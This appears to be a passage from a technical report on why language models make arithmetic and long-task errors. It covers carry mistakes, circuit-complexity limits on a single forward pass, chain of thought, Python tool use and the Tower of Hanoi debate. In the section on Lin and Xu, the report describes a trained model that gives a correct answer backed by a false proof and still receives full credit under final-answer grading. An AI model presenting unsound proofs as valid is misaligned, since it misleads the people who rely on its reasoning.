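*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) provides a larger sample, with 16,991 multiplications that small models answered directly. Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. It scored 66.6% on the 8,991 problems with one- or two-digit numbers, and 2,920 of its roughly 3,000 wrong answers there had a wrong tens digit.

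Across all the problems, when the model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A network that tracks whether a digit is even (the circle with T = 2) more reliably than it tracks the digit itself would make such mistakes. But the effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma 4 E2B, so it doesn't hold for all models. The noise model for carries also failed here, fitting worse than a flat line, perhaps because multiplication adds up many partial products.

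In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several larger models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write just the answer. Reasoning models may have worked privately first, so these aren't certain to be direct answers. The researchers looked for two kinds of mistake. In a close carry, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9 or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10. In a misalignment, it adds the numbers with one of them shifted sideways.

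| Model | Mistakes that are close carries or misalignments | More common kind |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | Close carries |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | Misalignments |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | Misalignments |

Both one-column lookahead and the noise model predict failures at close carries. These failures also seem to be independent of one another, so small error rates compound quickly. A typical 50-digit sum has about ten close columns, and if each failed 5% of the time, only 60% of such answers would be correct.

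Misalignment errors are consistent with the way tokenization obscures place value. GPT-5's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, and the model was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution avoided nearly all of these mistakes, but it still failed occasionally when it didn't use the tool or miscopied the result.

### Missing or unreliable

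A model can show the same tool gap whether it lacks a procedure or has an unreliable one, but examining its internal vectors can distinguish the two cases. Qwen3-4B's procedure for long additions is unreliable rather than missing, because its vectors contain the column sums and most of the carries, and its errors cluster near thresholds. Mistral and Gemma seem to lack part of the procedure. If the units digit isn't available when they write the hundreds digit, reading their vectors more precisely won't supply it.

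*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes another apparent gap. In a Llama-3.2-1B model trained on arithmetic, probes could read the last digit of each number being added but found almost no trace of the last digit of the sum. Accuracy still collapsed on longer additions, even with better internal representations of numbers.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports two attempts to control carries by editing a network's activity. Neither supported a simple account of how the network computes carries, but the paper warns that such results don't show that carry information is absent.

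*Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) ran a stronger test, in which an AI agent wrote an addition procedure directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model got at most 2% of sums right from 17 digits onward, and the 0.5-billion one from 9 digits onward. Steering the existing activity hardly helped, raising accuracy on sums of up to 12 digits from 63.5% to 64.7%. With the new weights, the models answered every test problem correctly up to 30 digits, although the agent had practiced only on sums of up to 12. The original models evidently lacked this procedure, even though their weights could hold it.

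Even the new procedure can account for carries from only a limited number of columns to the right. The agent itself reports that the procedure can fail when 5 to 8 consecutive columns, depending on the version, each add up to 9. A test of 3,000 random problems would contain fewer than one such run on average, so a perfect score doesn't rule out this weakness.

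## What a network of fixed depth cannot compute

The AI agent's new weights gave Qwen2.5 an addition procedure that training had not produced. Other tasks may be impossible with any weights, but only a mathematical proof can establish that. Such proofs come from circuit complexity, a branch of computer science that studies how many simple components a computation needs and how many layers those components must form.

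### Parallel and serial work

Suppose 1,000 people each hold a number. By working in pairs, they can add up the numbers in ten rounds. After the first round 500 people hold subtotals, after the second 250, and so on down to one. A person working alone would need 999 additions in a row. The group is faster because most of the additions don't depend on one another, so people can do them in parallel.

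Other jobs seem to be serial, meaning that each step has to wait for the one before. One example is to square 3, divide by 77 and keep the remainder, then repeat with each result, which gives the sequence 3, 9, 4, 16, 25. If 77 were replaced by a number with hundreds of digits, many people working at once could speed up each squaring. But as far as anyone knows, they couldn't skip a million steps ahead without knowing that number's factors.

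A forward pass runs through a fixed number of layers in sequence, and each layer processes every position in the text at once. A longer question therefore adds parallel computation but no sequential steps.

The usual way of doing a task is a poor guide to whether its steps must be done in order. Suppose a coin is under one of two cups, and there is a list of 1,000 instructions, each either "swap" or "leave". The coin ends up where it started if the number of swaps is even, and under the other cup if it's odd. Most people would follow the coin through the list, but a crowd could find it quickly by dividing up the list, counting the swaps in each part, and adding the counts.

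### Threshold circuits

A circuit is a set of connected gates, each of which takes bits (0s and 1s) as input and outputs one bit. Its size is the number of gates. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) defines its depth as the length of the longest path from an input bit to the output. Depth corresponds to the number of rounds.

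A threshold gate puts out 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. Two layers of these gates can find the coin. Write 1 for "swap" and 0 for "leave", and let gate Tₖ in the first layer check whether there are at least k swaps. With three swaps in a list of five instructions, T₁, T₂ and T₃ put out 1, while T₄ and T₅ put out 0. The second layer works out

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + T₅

which is 1 if the number of swaps is odd and 0 if it is even. (NOT gates, which flip a bit, take care of the minus signs.) A million instructions would need about a million gates in the first layer, but no more layers.

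TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve. Polynomial size means that the circuit's size grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. The gates can have any number of inputs.

In NC1, each gate has at most two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to log n, so doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of layers. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1, because a shallow tree of two-input gates can do the same counting as one threshold gate.

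### The ceiling on a single pass

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute anything a transformer can compute in one forward pass. The theorem assumes that the number of layers stays the same as the input grows, and that the network stores its numbers with about log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. That is fairly generous, since 20 bits are enough to number the positions in a text of a million tokens. With unlimited precision, a network could pack the whole input into a single number, and the proof would fail.

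The proof replaces the transformer with gates one part at a time. If a part takes in k bits, a circuit can store its outputs for all 2ᵏ possible inputs in a lookup table. When k is c × log₂ n for a constant c, the table has nᶜ rows, which is polynomial in n, and three layers of gates can look up the right one. Such tables can replace the parts that turn tokens into vectors, compare two positions in attention, and carry out the feed-forward step.

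That leaves attention's weighted sum over all n positions. Threshold circuits can add n numbers of this precision, to a good enough approximation, in a fixed number of layers, written d⊕. A transformer with d layers then becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕) × d

If d⊕ were 5, a 32-layer transformer would become a circuit 611 layers deep. That depth is the same for ten tokens as for a million, because the formula doesn't include the input length n. An earlier proof covered only a simplified kind of attention, but this proof works for any attention function.

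A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so each input length needs its own circuit. A designer could therefore build answers that are hard to compute into each one. To rule this out, Merrill and Sabharwal also proved a uniform version of the result, in which a single program with very little memory has to generate all the circuits. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) tightens this condition further and translates any such transformer into a logical sentence. The sentence can use "for every position", "for some position" and "for most positions", as in "most positions hold the letter b".

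A converse result shows that the upper bound is fairly tight. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) proves that fixed-depth transformers can solve every problem in TC0 when given polynomially many blank "pause" tokens. The construction assigns pause tokens to a circuit's gates and their inputs, then uses attention to count how many of each gate's inputs are 1. If three of a gate's five inputs are 1, attending equally to all five gives an average of 0.6. Multiplying by 5 gives the count, 3, which the network can compare with the gate's threshold.

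Pause tokens make the network wider, because the model processes them all in the same pass. This may be part of why spaces between digits helped Satariyan and colleagues' multiplication network, though the theorem doesn't show that a network would learn to use the spaces this way.

### Shuffling five objects

The coin was easy to track because counting was enough. Five objects in a line are harder. The table shows four shuffles, one per row, and lists where each shuffle moves the object in each place. For example, the first shuffle moves the object in place 1 to place 2.

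| | From place 1 | From place 2 | From place 3 | From place 4 | From place 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Second shuffle | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Third shuffle | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Fourth shuffle | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| First two combined | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| Last two combined | 5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| All four combined | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The object that starts in place 1 moves to 2, returns to 1, stays there and ends at 5. One can follow all five objects this way, shuffle by shuffle. Alternatively, one person can combine the first two shuffles while another combines the last two, and then they can combine the results. With pairing, 1,000 shuffles take ten rounds and a million take 20. For n shuffles, the number of rounds grows with log n, so the problem is in NC1.

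To show that combining a list of shuffles (composing permutations) is in TC0, someone would have to find a method whose number of rounds doesn't grow with the length of the list. Such a method exists for up to four objects, because the shuffles break down into stages of counting. Shuffles of five objects don't all break down this way. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a list of five-object shuffles, so a fixed-depth method for combining them would put all of NC1 inside TC0.

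Evaluating a true-or-false formula with nested brackets is equally hard. Running an arbitrary circuit or program is probably harder, because circuits and programs can represent any polynomial-time computation.

### The unproved assumption

Most researchers believe that TC0 and NC1 are different, but nobody seems to have proved it by the end of 2026. *All reports in year 2026* (2026), a listing from ECCC, an online archive for complexity theory, includes roughly a hundred papers from that autumn, and none announces a proof either way. The claim that a transformer cannot track five objects in one pass therefore depends on the two classes being different.

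The missing proof that TC0 and NC1 differ is surprisingly close to a known one. A circuit of depth d that checks whether a number of swaps is odd is known to need at least roughly n^(1 + 1/cᵈ) connections between its gates, where n is the number of inputs and c is about 2.41. Lijie Chen and Roei Tell showed in 2019 that proving bounds of this form for every c above 1, on a problem as hard as the shuffles, would separate TC0 from NC1. As of August 2026, nobody had improved on 2.41.

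Related problems have been solved quickly. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP in November. This result shows that the permanent, a quantity computed from an n × n table of numbers, has no polynomial-size circuits made of addition and multiplication gates. It doesn't establish what shallow threshold circuits, which operate on bits, can compute.

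In October, a paper listed by ECCC raised the best lower bound for an explicit problem on ordinary circuits of any depth from 3.1n gates to 3.5n. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, an OpenAI paper from November contained a lower bound that grows faster than n. For some positive a, checking whether a list contains duplicates takes at least n(log n)ᵃ gates.

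That is a big advance, but separating TC0 from NC1 requires ruling out fixed-depth circuits of every polynomial size, including n¹⁰⁰. Finding duplicates is also easy for shallow circuits, which can compare every pair in the list at once.

Some limits on a single pass don't depend on the assumption. A computer with memory proportional to log n can simulate the uniform version of TC0, and some problems provably need far more memory than that. But these problems are much harder than anything in a mathematics benchmark.

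### Long multiplication is inside TC0

Adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length are all in TC0, which is easy to miss because people learn them as long serial procedures. William Hesse, Eric Allender and David Barrington (2002) completed the proof in *Uniform Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits for Division and Iterated Multiplication*.

A circuit can add two numbers without working through the columns one by one, even though a carry can depend on every column to its right. A column creates a carry if its digits add up to 10 or more, and passes one on if they add up to 9. So a carry reaches a given column exactly when some column to its right creates one and every column in between passes it on. In 147 + 255, the units create a carry and the tens pass it on to the hundreds. A circuit can check every pair of source and destination columns at once, about 5,000 pairs for two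 100-digit numbers.

To multiply two numbers, a circuit can compute all the products of single digits at once (49 of them for two seven-digit numbers). It then has to add the shifted rows, and adding many numbers at fixed depth is the same operation that Merrill and Sabharwal needed in their analysis of attention.

Division takes more work. To divide by y, a circuit can first scale y to lie between ½ and 1, set u = 1 − y, and use

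1/y = 1 + u + u² + u³ + …

For y = 0.8, the first four terms give 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 = 1.248, and the exact value of 1/y is 1.25. The circuit can compute all the powers at once instead of computing each from the one before. The hard part was showing that a circuit of fixed depth can multiply many numbers together. It does this by using their remainders after division by many small primes.

The depth theorem therefore doesn't explain why a model fails at seven-digit multiplication or why Codex got the discount wrong on the $3,921,772.0722 bag. Those failures could come from training, noise or the way the model reads digits. Two layers were enough for Bai and colleagues' network to learn to multiply four-digit numbers directly.

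In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li and colleagues prove a stricter theorem that does exclude long multiplication. It applies to networks that store each number with the same few bits however long the input is. In one pass, these networks can solve only problems in AC0, a smaller class whose fixed-depth circuits use AND and OR gates instead of threshold gates. AC0 includes addition but provably not multiplication.

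Real networks have fixed precision, so direct multiplication must eventually fail as the numbers get longer. The theorem doesn't establish that this happens at seven digits or at any other particular length.

### What written steps add

Written steps add serial depth, which blank pause tokens can't do because they carry no results forward.

A model tracking the five objects can write down their arrangement after each shuffle, so each step requires only the last arrangement and the next shuffle. With 120 possible arrangements and 120 possible shuffles, a table of 14,400 entries covers every step, and the same small network can handle a list of shuffles of any length.

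In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Guhao Feng, Bohang Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied this idea to mathematics. One task was evaluating expressions with nested brackets, using remainders to keep the numbers from growing. They proved that if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer of fixed depth can give the answers directly for expressions of every length, unless its size grows faster than any polynomial. A transformer of fixed size can evaluate them by writing out the simplification one operation at a time. They also proved both results for systems of linear equations.

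Longer numbers and deeper nesting therefore affect a calculation's complexity very differently. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers is in TC0, and so is adding 1,000 numbers, but evaluating 1,000 nested operations on single digits probably isn't.

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how the power of a transformer grows with the number of steps it writes:

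| Written steps | For an input of 1,000 tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems in TC0 at most |
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Only slightly more, and nothing that needs more than about log n bits of memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Any task that can be done by reading the input once with a fixed amount of memory, including the five objects |
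| Polynomial in n | For example, 1,000,000 | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by analyzing circuits. With T written steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit with T gates, roughly by writing down one gate's output at a time. They also trained small transformers on composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating circuits. Written steps greatly raised accuracy, especially in networks with few layers.

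These theorems all show that suitable weights exist. They don't guarantee that training will find those weights or that a trained model will run for a million steps without error.

### Code against direct answers, and code against written working

The depth limit applies when a model has to answer immediately. If a question requires more serial steps than a forward pass provides, the model can't do them all, but a Python program can loop as many times as necessary. So when programs beat direct answers on long serial tasks, limited depth is a reasonable explanation.

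The theorem also applies when a model writes a program and has to predict its output immediately. No network of fixed depth can do this for every program that runs in polynomial time, unless TC0 contains all polynomial-time problems. But most programs for grade-school problems have only a few lines of arithmetic and no loops, so the theorem cannot explain why Codex scored as low as 23.2% on GSM8K in this setting.

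With enough steps, chain of thought can carry out any polynomial-time computation, just as Python can. So if a model that writes out its work still does better with programs, fixed depth alone can't explain the difference. There must be another cause, such as errors in individual steps, a poor choice of steps, or too few tokens to write them all.

In Tong and colleagues' comparison, the models could reason in writing before they answered, yet they still did far better with Python. Some of the problems required dynamic programming, which builds up an answer by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. Tong and colleagues made these problems harder by enlarging the table. Guhao Feng's group proved that a transformer of fixed size can do dynamic programming by writing out the table's entries, so the network's depth alone can't explain Python's lead on such tasks.

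Under the theorems, written steps have the same power whether they are in English or in code. That does fit one feature of those results, since without Python the models scored about the same with both.

### What a theorem about all lengths says about one model

TC0 and NC1 describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. For inputs up to any fixed length, every task is in TC0, because a large enough lookup table can store all the answers. If the classes differ, the theorem implies that a fixed network must eventually fail at tracking five objects, but it doesn't show whether that happens at ten shuffles or ten billion.

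The pairing method suggests that a network of fixed depth could handle long lists of shuffles. A million shuffles take 20 rounds, so an 80-layer network has four layers for each round. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that transformers can solve problems of this kind with depth that grows only with log n. Text-davinci-003 gained a lot from writing out the values in Tracking Shuffled Objects, probably because it hadn't learned to combine swaps in parallel rather than because it had too few layers. The lists of swaps are so short that it could have had enough.

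A task inside TC0 can also be too much for a particular network. TC0 allows any fixed depth and any polynomial size, but a real model might have too few layers or too small a vector. Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu (2024) proved such a limit in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer*, without assuming anything about TC0. Their task is to apply several functions in a row, each given in the input as a table, using the output of one to find the right entry in the next. To do L such lookups in one pass, a transformer with L layers needs vectors whose size grows as a power of the length of the input. One more layer makes the task exponentially easier, and so does chain of thought.

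### How many steps a task needs

A polynomial number of steps can still be too many to be practical, so researchers have begun to work out the minimum for particular tasks. Pablo Barceló, Alexander Kozachinskiy and Tomasz Steifer studied one-layer transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head attends to just one position, in *Ehrenfeucht-Haussler Rank and Chain of Thought* (2025). These transformers need exactly k written steps to follow a chain of k lookups or to find the position of the k-th 1 in a list of bits.

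*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), by Alireza Amiri, Xinting Huang and colleagues, extends this kind of analysis to networks with any fixed number of layers. It shows that several tasks, including multiplication and checking whether the input has an odd number of 1s, require a number of written steps that grows roughly in proportion to the input's length. Both tasks are in TC0, but hard attention can't take the averages that make counting easy. Ordinary attention can, so these minimums don't carry over directly to real models. They may still be a better guide to how real models behave than membership in TC0, since trained models often need written steps for tasks that shallow circuits can do.

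Counting the work a transformer does gives a more general minimum for the number of tokens it must write. Each new token can attend to all the earlier ones, so writing t tokens after a question of n tokens takes work that grows with about (n + t)². A job that needs T operations therefore needs at least about √T written tokens when T is much larger than n². A search through 2⁶⁰ possibilities would need at least roughly a billion tokens, ignoring constant factors. A Python program would also have to check all 2⁶⁰ possibilities, but the model could write that program in a few lines.

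## Long loops, searches and the cost of writing every step

When a language model works through a loop without an interpreter, each repetition uses tokens and is another chance to make a mistake. Neither problem matters much in a grade-school question with four calculations, but either can make the model fail at a task with a thousand.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is pⁿ. For the 50 additions in Chen and colleagues' example, with p = 0.9, that is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Recent models are far more accurate at a single addition, but even at 99.9% per step, a model would complete 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

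*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* turns the formula around. The longest task that a model can finish with probability s is

H = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 50 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | Practically 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 61% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

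Cutting a model's error rate per step to a tenth lets it complete tasks about ten times as long. An improvement from 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy would hardly show on a test of single steps. Python's error rate is practically zero at any length, so the advantage of using it depends on the length of the task as well as the model's ability.

### Where the formula fails

Real mistakes aren't independent. Suppose a model makes one mistake per 1,000 steps on average, but in bursts of ten. Then only about one in ten runs of 1,000 steps contains a burst, so the chance of a clean run is about 90%, compared with 37% if mistakes were independent. This is one reason an average error rate can't predict success on a long task. Raju and Netrapalli also found signs that errors at different points in an answer are correlated.

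The error rate can also rise during a task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn names a word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total. When they answered directly, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have made no mistakes in 86% of its runs by then.

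The researchers then replaced some of the models' earlier answers with wrong ones. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. This is probably because training teaches a model to continue a text in keeping with what came before, including its errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before each answer didn't have this problem.

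Written working also lets a model correct itself. If a model makes one mistake per 1,000 steps but corrects nine out of ten, its chance of finishing 1,000 steps without an uncorrected mistake rises from 37% to 90%. Some models from 2025 could already carry out long calculations without tools. With written working, GPT-5 added up 2,176 dictionary entries in one turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean roughly one uncorrected mistake per 10,000 steps. Without written working, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't add up more than about six entries.

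### What a loop costs in tokens

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) compare how many tokens it takes to express the same method in code and in words. A Python program that checks every number up to 10 million takes a few dozen tokens, about as many as one that checks ten numbers. A model working in words has to write out each check. At 20 tokens per check, it would reach the 16,384-token limit used in their experiments after about 800 numbers.

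Their other examples include a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns, which one library call can solve but which would take hundreds of millions of operations by hand. A short program can also search a large network of connected points, while describing that search in words requires writing down each point and connection it reaches.

These comparisons don't count the text needed to write out the data. A system of 1,000 equations can have a million coefficients, so the program stays short only if it can read them from a file or generate them from a rule.

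A model working in words also doesn't have to write out every step of a loop. To add up the numbers from 1 to N, it can use the formula N(N + 1)/2, which takes about the same number of tokens for any N. The token count is therefore a property of the method rather than the question, and a model without tools may be able to find a method that uses fewer tokens.

### Two theorems about tools

Earlier theoretical work had argued that reinforcement learning can make a model's existing solutions more or less likely but can't produce new ones. Lin and Xu set out to prove that a tool removes this limit. A language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so no text is impossible for it. Lin and Xu therefore count a solution as within reach only if the model writes it with a probability of at least ε.

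Their first theorem concerns a family of problems for which a model with a tool can reach everything that the same model can reach without one, and more besides. The proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary black box that returns a random string of m bits for each new input and repeats the same string if asked again. A model with access to the box can look up the string. Without access, it has to guess, so

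P(solution without the tool) = P(solution with the tool) × 2⁻ᵐ

For a 256-bit string, the last factor is about 1 in 10⁷⁷.

No amount of computation would help the model that lacks the tool, because nothing in the question determines the answer. The theorem is about access to information that only one of the models has. Arithmetic is different, because 93 + 39 has only one answer and anyone can work it out. Lin and Xu call the box an idealization of real hash functions such as SHA-256, but SHA-256 is a published procedure that a model could in principle carry out in writing.

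The claim that a model loses nothing by having the tool also has a gap. The proof relies on the fact that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it. This shows that every solution in words keeps some probability, but not that the probability stays above ε, since a model that has learned to rely on code might rarely write its old solutions.

The second theorem concerns the token budget, the largest number of tokens a model may write for one answer. For any budget, some problem size makes a method too long to carry out in words, while the program still fits. This follows almost directly from the comparison of loops. The theorem doesn't give that size, and it compares the two models only on the same method, so it doesn't rule out a shorter method in words.

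Neither theorem explains errors in ordinary arithmetic. Codex hadn't run out of tokens when it miscalculated the discounted price of a bag. Long multiplication of two seven-digit numbers takes about 500 tokens, at ten tokens for each product of two digits. At that rate, a budget of 16,384 tokens is enough to multiply numbers of up to about 40 digits.

### What Qwen3-8B gained

Lin and Xu also trained Qwen3-8B to use Python, with reinforcement learning on 10,000 math problems. They tested it on the AIME and on 512 of the hardest problems in Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level questions. Their main measure was pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. It is meant to show what a model can solve at all, even if unreliably.

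| Benchmark | Text, one answer | With Python, one answer | Text, any of 256 | With Python, any of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 problems | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

On the Omni-MATH problems, the model with Python needed 8 attempts to match the text model's result with 256. It solved 79 problems (15.4% of the set) that the text model never solved, and failed on 9 (1.8%) that the text model did solve.

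However, the model with Python had been through reinforcement learning, while the text model in this comparison was the original Qwen3-8B. Lin and Xu did train a text-only model with reinforcement learning, but they report only its average accuracy, not its pass@k. The gap therefore reflects both the tool and the training. In ReTool, Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their text-only model with reinforcement learning too.

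The mismatch probably matters most for single answers, which reinforcement learning usually improves a lot. It may matter less with 256 attempts, since earlier research found that, given enough attempts, the original models overtook the versions trained this way on text alone. If that also holds for Qwen3-8B, the original model is a fairly strong baseline. The token limit may also have cut off some long solutions written in words.

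Python also helped on problems that seemed badly suited to it. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each problem from 1 to 5 by how directly a standard algorithm would solve it. On problems rated 2.5 or lower, Python still raised the share the model solved within 256 attempts by about 9 percentage points. They conclude that the interpreter does more than calculate or run standard algorithms.

### Three uses of code

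Lin and Xu describe three ways in which the trained model used Python. In the first, it reasons its way to a form of the problem that a program can solve. One question asks how many pairs (m, n), with both numbers up to 100, allow a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b to fit in a circle of radius a + b. The model showed that such a polygon exists when

m × arcsin(x/2) + n × arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

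has a solution with x between 0 and 1, excluding ½. It then had Python test all 10,000 pairs for a change of sign and got the correct answer, 940.

Writing out those tests in words would take tens of thousands of arcsines, which is too many to be practical. But the problem can be solved without the search by checking whether the left side is above or below π at just three places (near x = 0, at ½ and near 1). The results depend on whether n is below 6, m + n is above 12 and m is below 6, and the pairs are then easy to count by hand.

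The second use is exploration. Another question asks for the largest λ such that, for any positive p, q, r and s, at least one of two cubic equations has a solution a + bi with |b| ≥ λ|a|. The model set all four numbers to 1 and found a ratio |b|/|a| of √3. It used Python to solve some other cases, found no smaller ratio among their complex solutions, and answered √3, which is correct.

The model then wrote a proof that every complex solution has a ratio of at least √3. This is false, because the equation z³ + 3z² + 3.01z + 1.01 = 0 has the solutions −1 ± 0.1i, whose ratio is 0.1. Grading by final answers gives a response like this full credit despite the false proof. This may account for part of the 9-point gain on abstract problems, since a few numerical experiments can suggest an answer that the model can't prove.

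The third use is plain calculation, for example finding the perimeter of a triangle from coordinates after the model has worked out a plan.

A further experiment suggests that using code earlier and more often doesn't necessarily help. Lin and Xu changed the training to encourage early use of Python. On AIME 2025, the model then made its first call after about 1,000 tokens instead of 4,000 and averaged 3.3 calls per problem instead of 1.3, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

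### The Tower of Hanoi

The argument over what failures on long tasks mean has centered on one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for 5 disks, 255 for 8 and 1,023 for 10. A simple rule gives each move, so bigger puzzles mainly require carrying out more moves.

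In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave this puzzle to reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI. The models had no tools but could write up to 64,000 tokens in the main tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks. Accuracy began to collapse at 7 or 8 disks and soon reached zero. Near that point the models started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. The researchers concluded that such models have basic limits in reasoning and exact computation.

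*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the test was measuring output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a budget of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13, so the limit doesn't explain the collapse at 8. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at 6 or 7 disks because it wrongly assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step. Lawsen now argues that models stop early by choice, and cites one that broke off "to avoid making this too long".

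Stopping early can explain a missing move but not an illegal one. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move usually came long before the model reached any limit, at around move 40 of 255 with 8 disks and within the first 100 or so of 1,023 with 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed before move 50 with 12 disks. These results are also hard to explain by a constant error rate, which would put the first mistake at about the same move whatever the number of disks.

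Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output limits explain the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. In ten attempts at each size, the model still had trouble at around 8 disks. They take this as evidence of a limit in the model's reasoning as well as its output. But asking for fewer moves at a time doesn't reduce the total number that must be right, so errors can still add up. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), which allowed 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to 8 disks, also concludes that token limits were not the main obstacle.

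They also retested River Crossing, another puzzle from the Apple study, in which pairs of people cross a river in a small boat. The original test had included cases with no solution. On solvable cases, Gemini solved puzzles with 100 pairs and up to 200 moves when the boat held four people, but struggled with 4 or 5 pairs when it held three. So the number of moves alone is a poor guide to difficulty, perhaps because the long solutions repeat a simple pattern of trips.

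### Did the models know the method?

Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, and accuracy didn't improve. They see this as a sign of weak reasoning, since following a method should be easier than finding one. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* points out that the models must already have known the method, because they followed it correctly for many moves. In that case, supplying it again wouldn't help, because the models would be failing to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues got the same result with a less familiar checker-jumping puzzle, so prior knowledge may not be the whole explanation.

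Lawsen asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, to write a Lua program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They almost always succeeded, in fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Listing the 32,767 moves would have taken over 300,000 tokens. The program is a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have remembered it rather than worked it out. Either way, they knew the method, so their failure at 8 disks had another cause.

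Shojaee and colleagues object that a test with tools would reveal nothing about reasoning. They compare it to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. It is reasonable to ban software from that exam, but a slip on line 40 of a long calculation doesn't mean the student doesn't understand integration.

Raju and Netrapalli tried to remove the need for reasoning. They gave models a 10-disk puzzle with randomly labeled disks, asked for only the first c moves, and supplied a rule for finding which disk to move from the move's number in binary. Move 12, for example, is 1100 in binary. The lowest 1 is in the third place from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still collapsed as c grew, following their curve for accumulated noise. So accuracy can collapse even when the choice of disk is almost mechanical, though the good fit doesn't prove that noise is the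 cause.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) provides the strongest evidence that single moves aren't the problem. Its system completed the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Each call to a model handled just one step. The system discarded suspicious-looking answers and kept sampling until one answer was k votes ahead. If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree with one another, the chance of choosing the wrong move is

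1 ÷ (1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ)

At 99% accuracy per step and a required lead of four votes, the chance of choosing a wrong move at any step is about 1 in 100 million, which would give a 99% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be practically zero. But voting can't help if a model makes the same mistake every time it is given a certain position.

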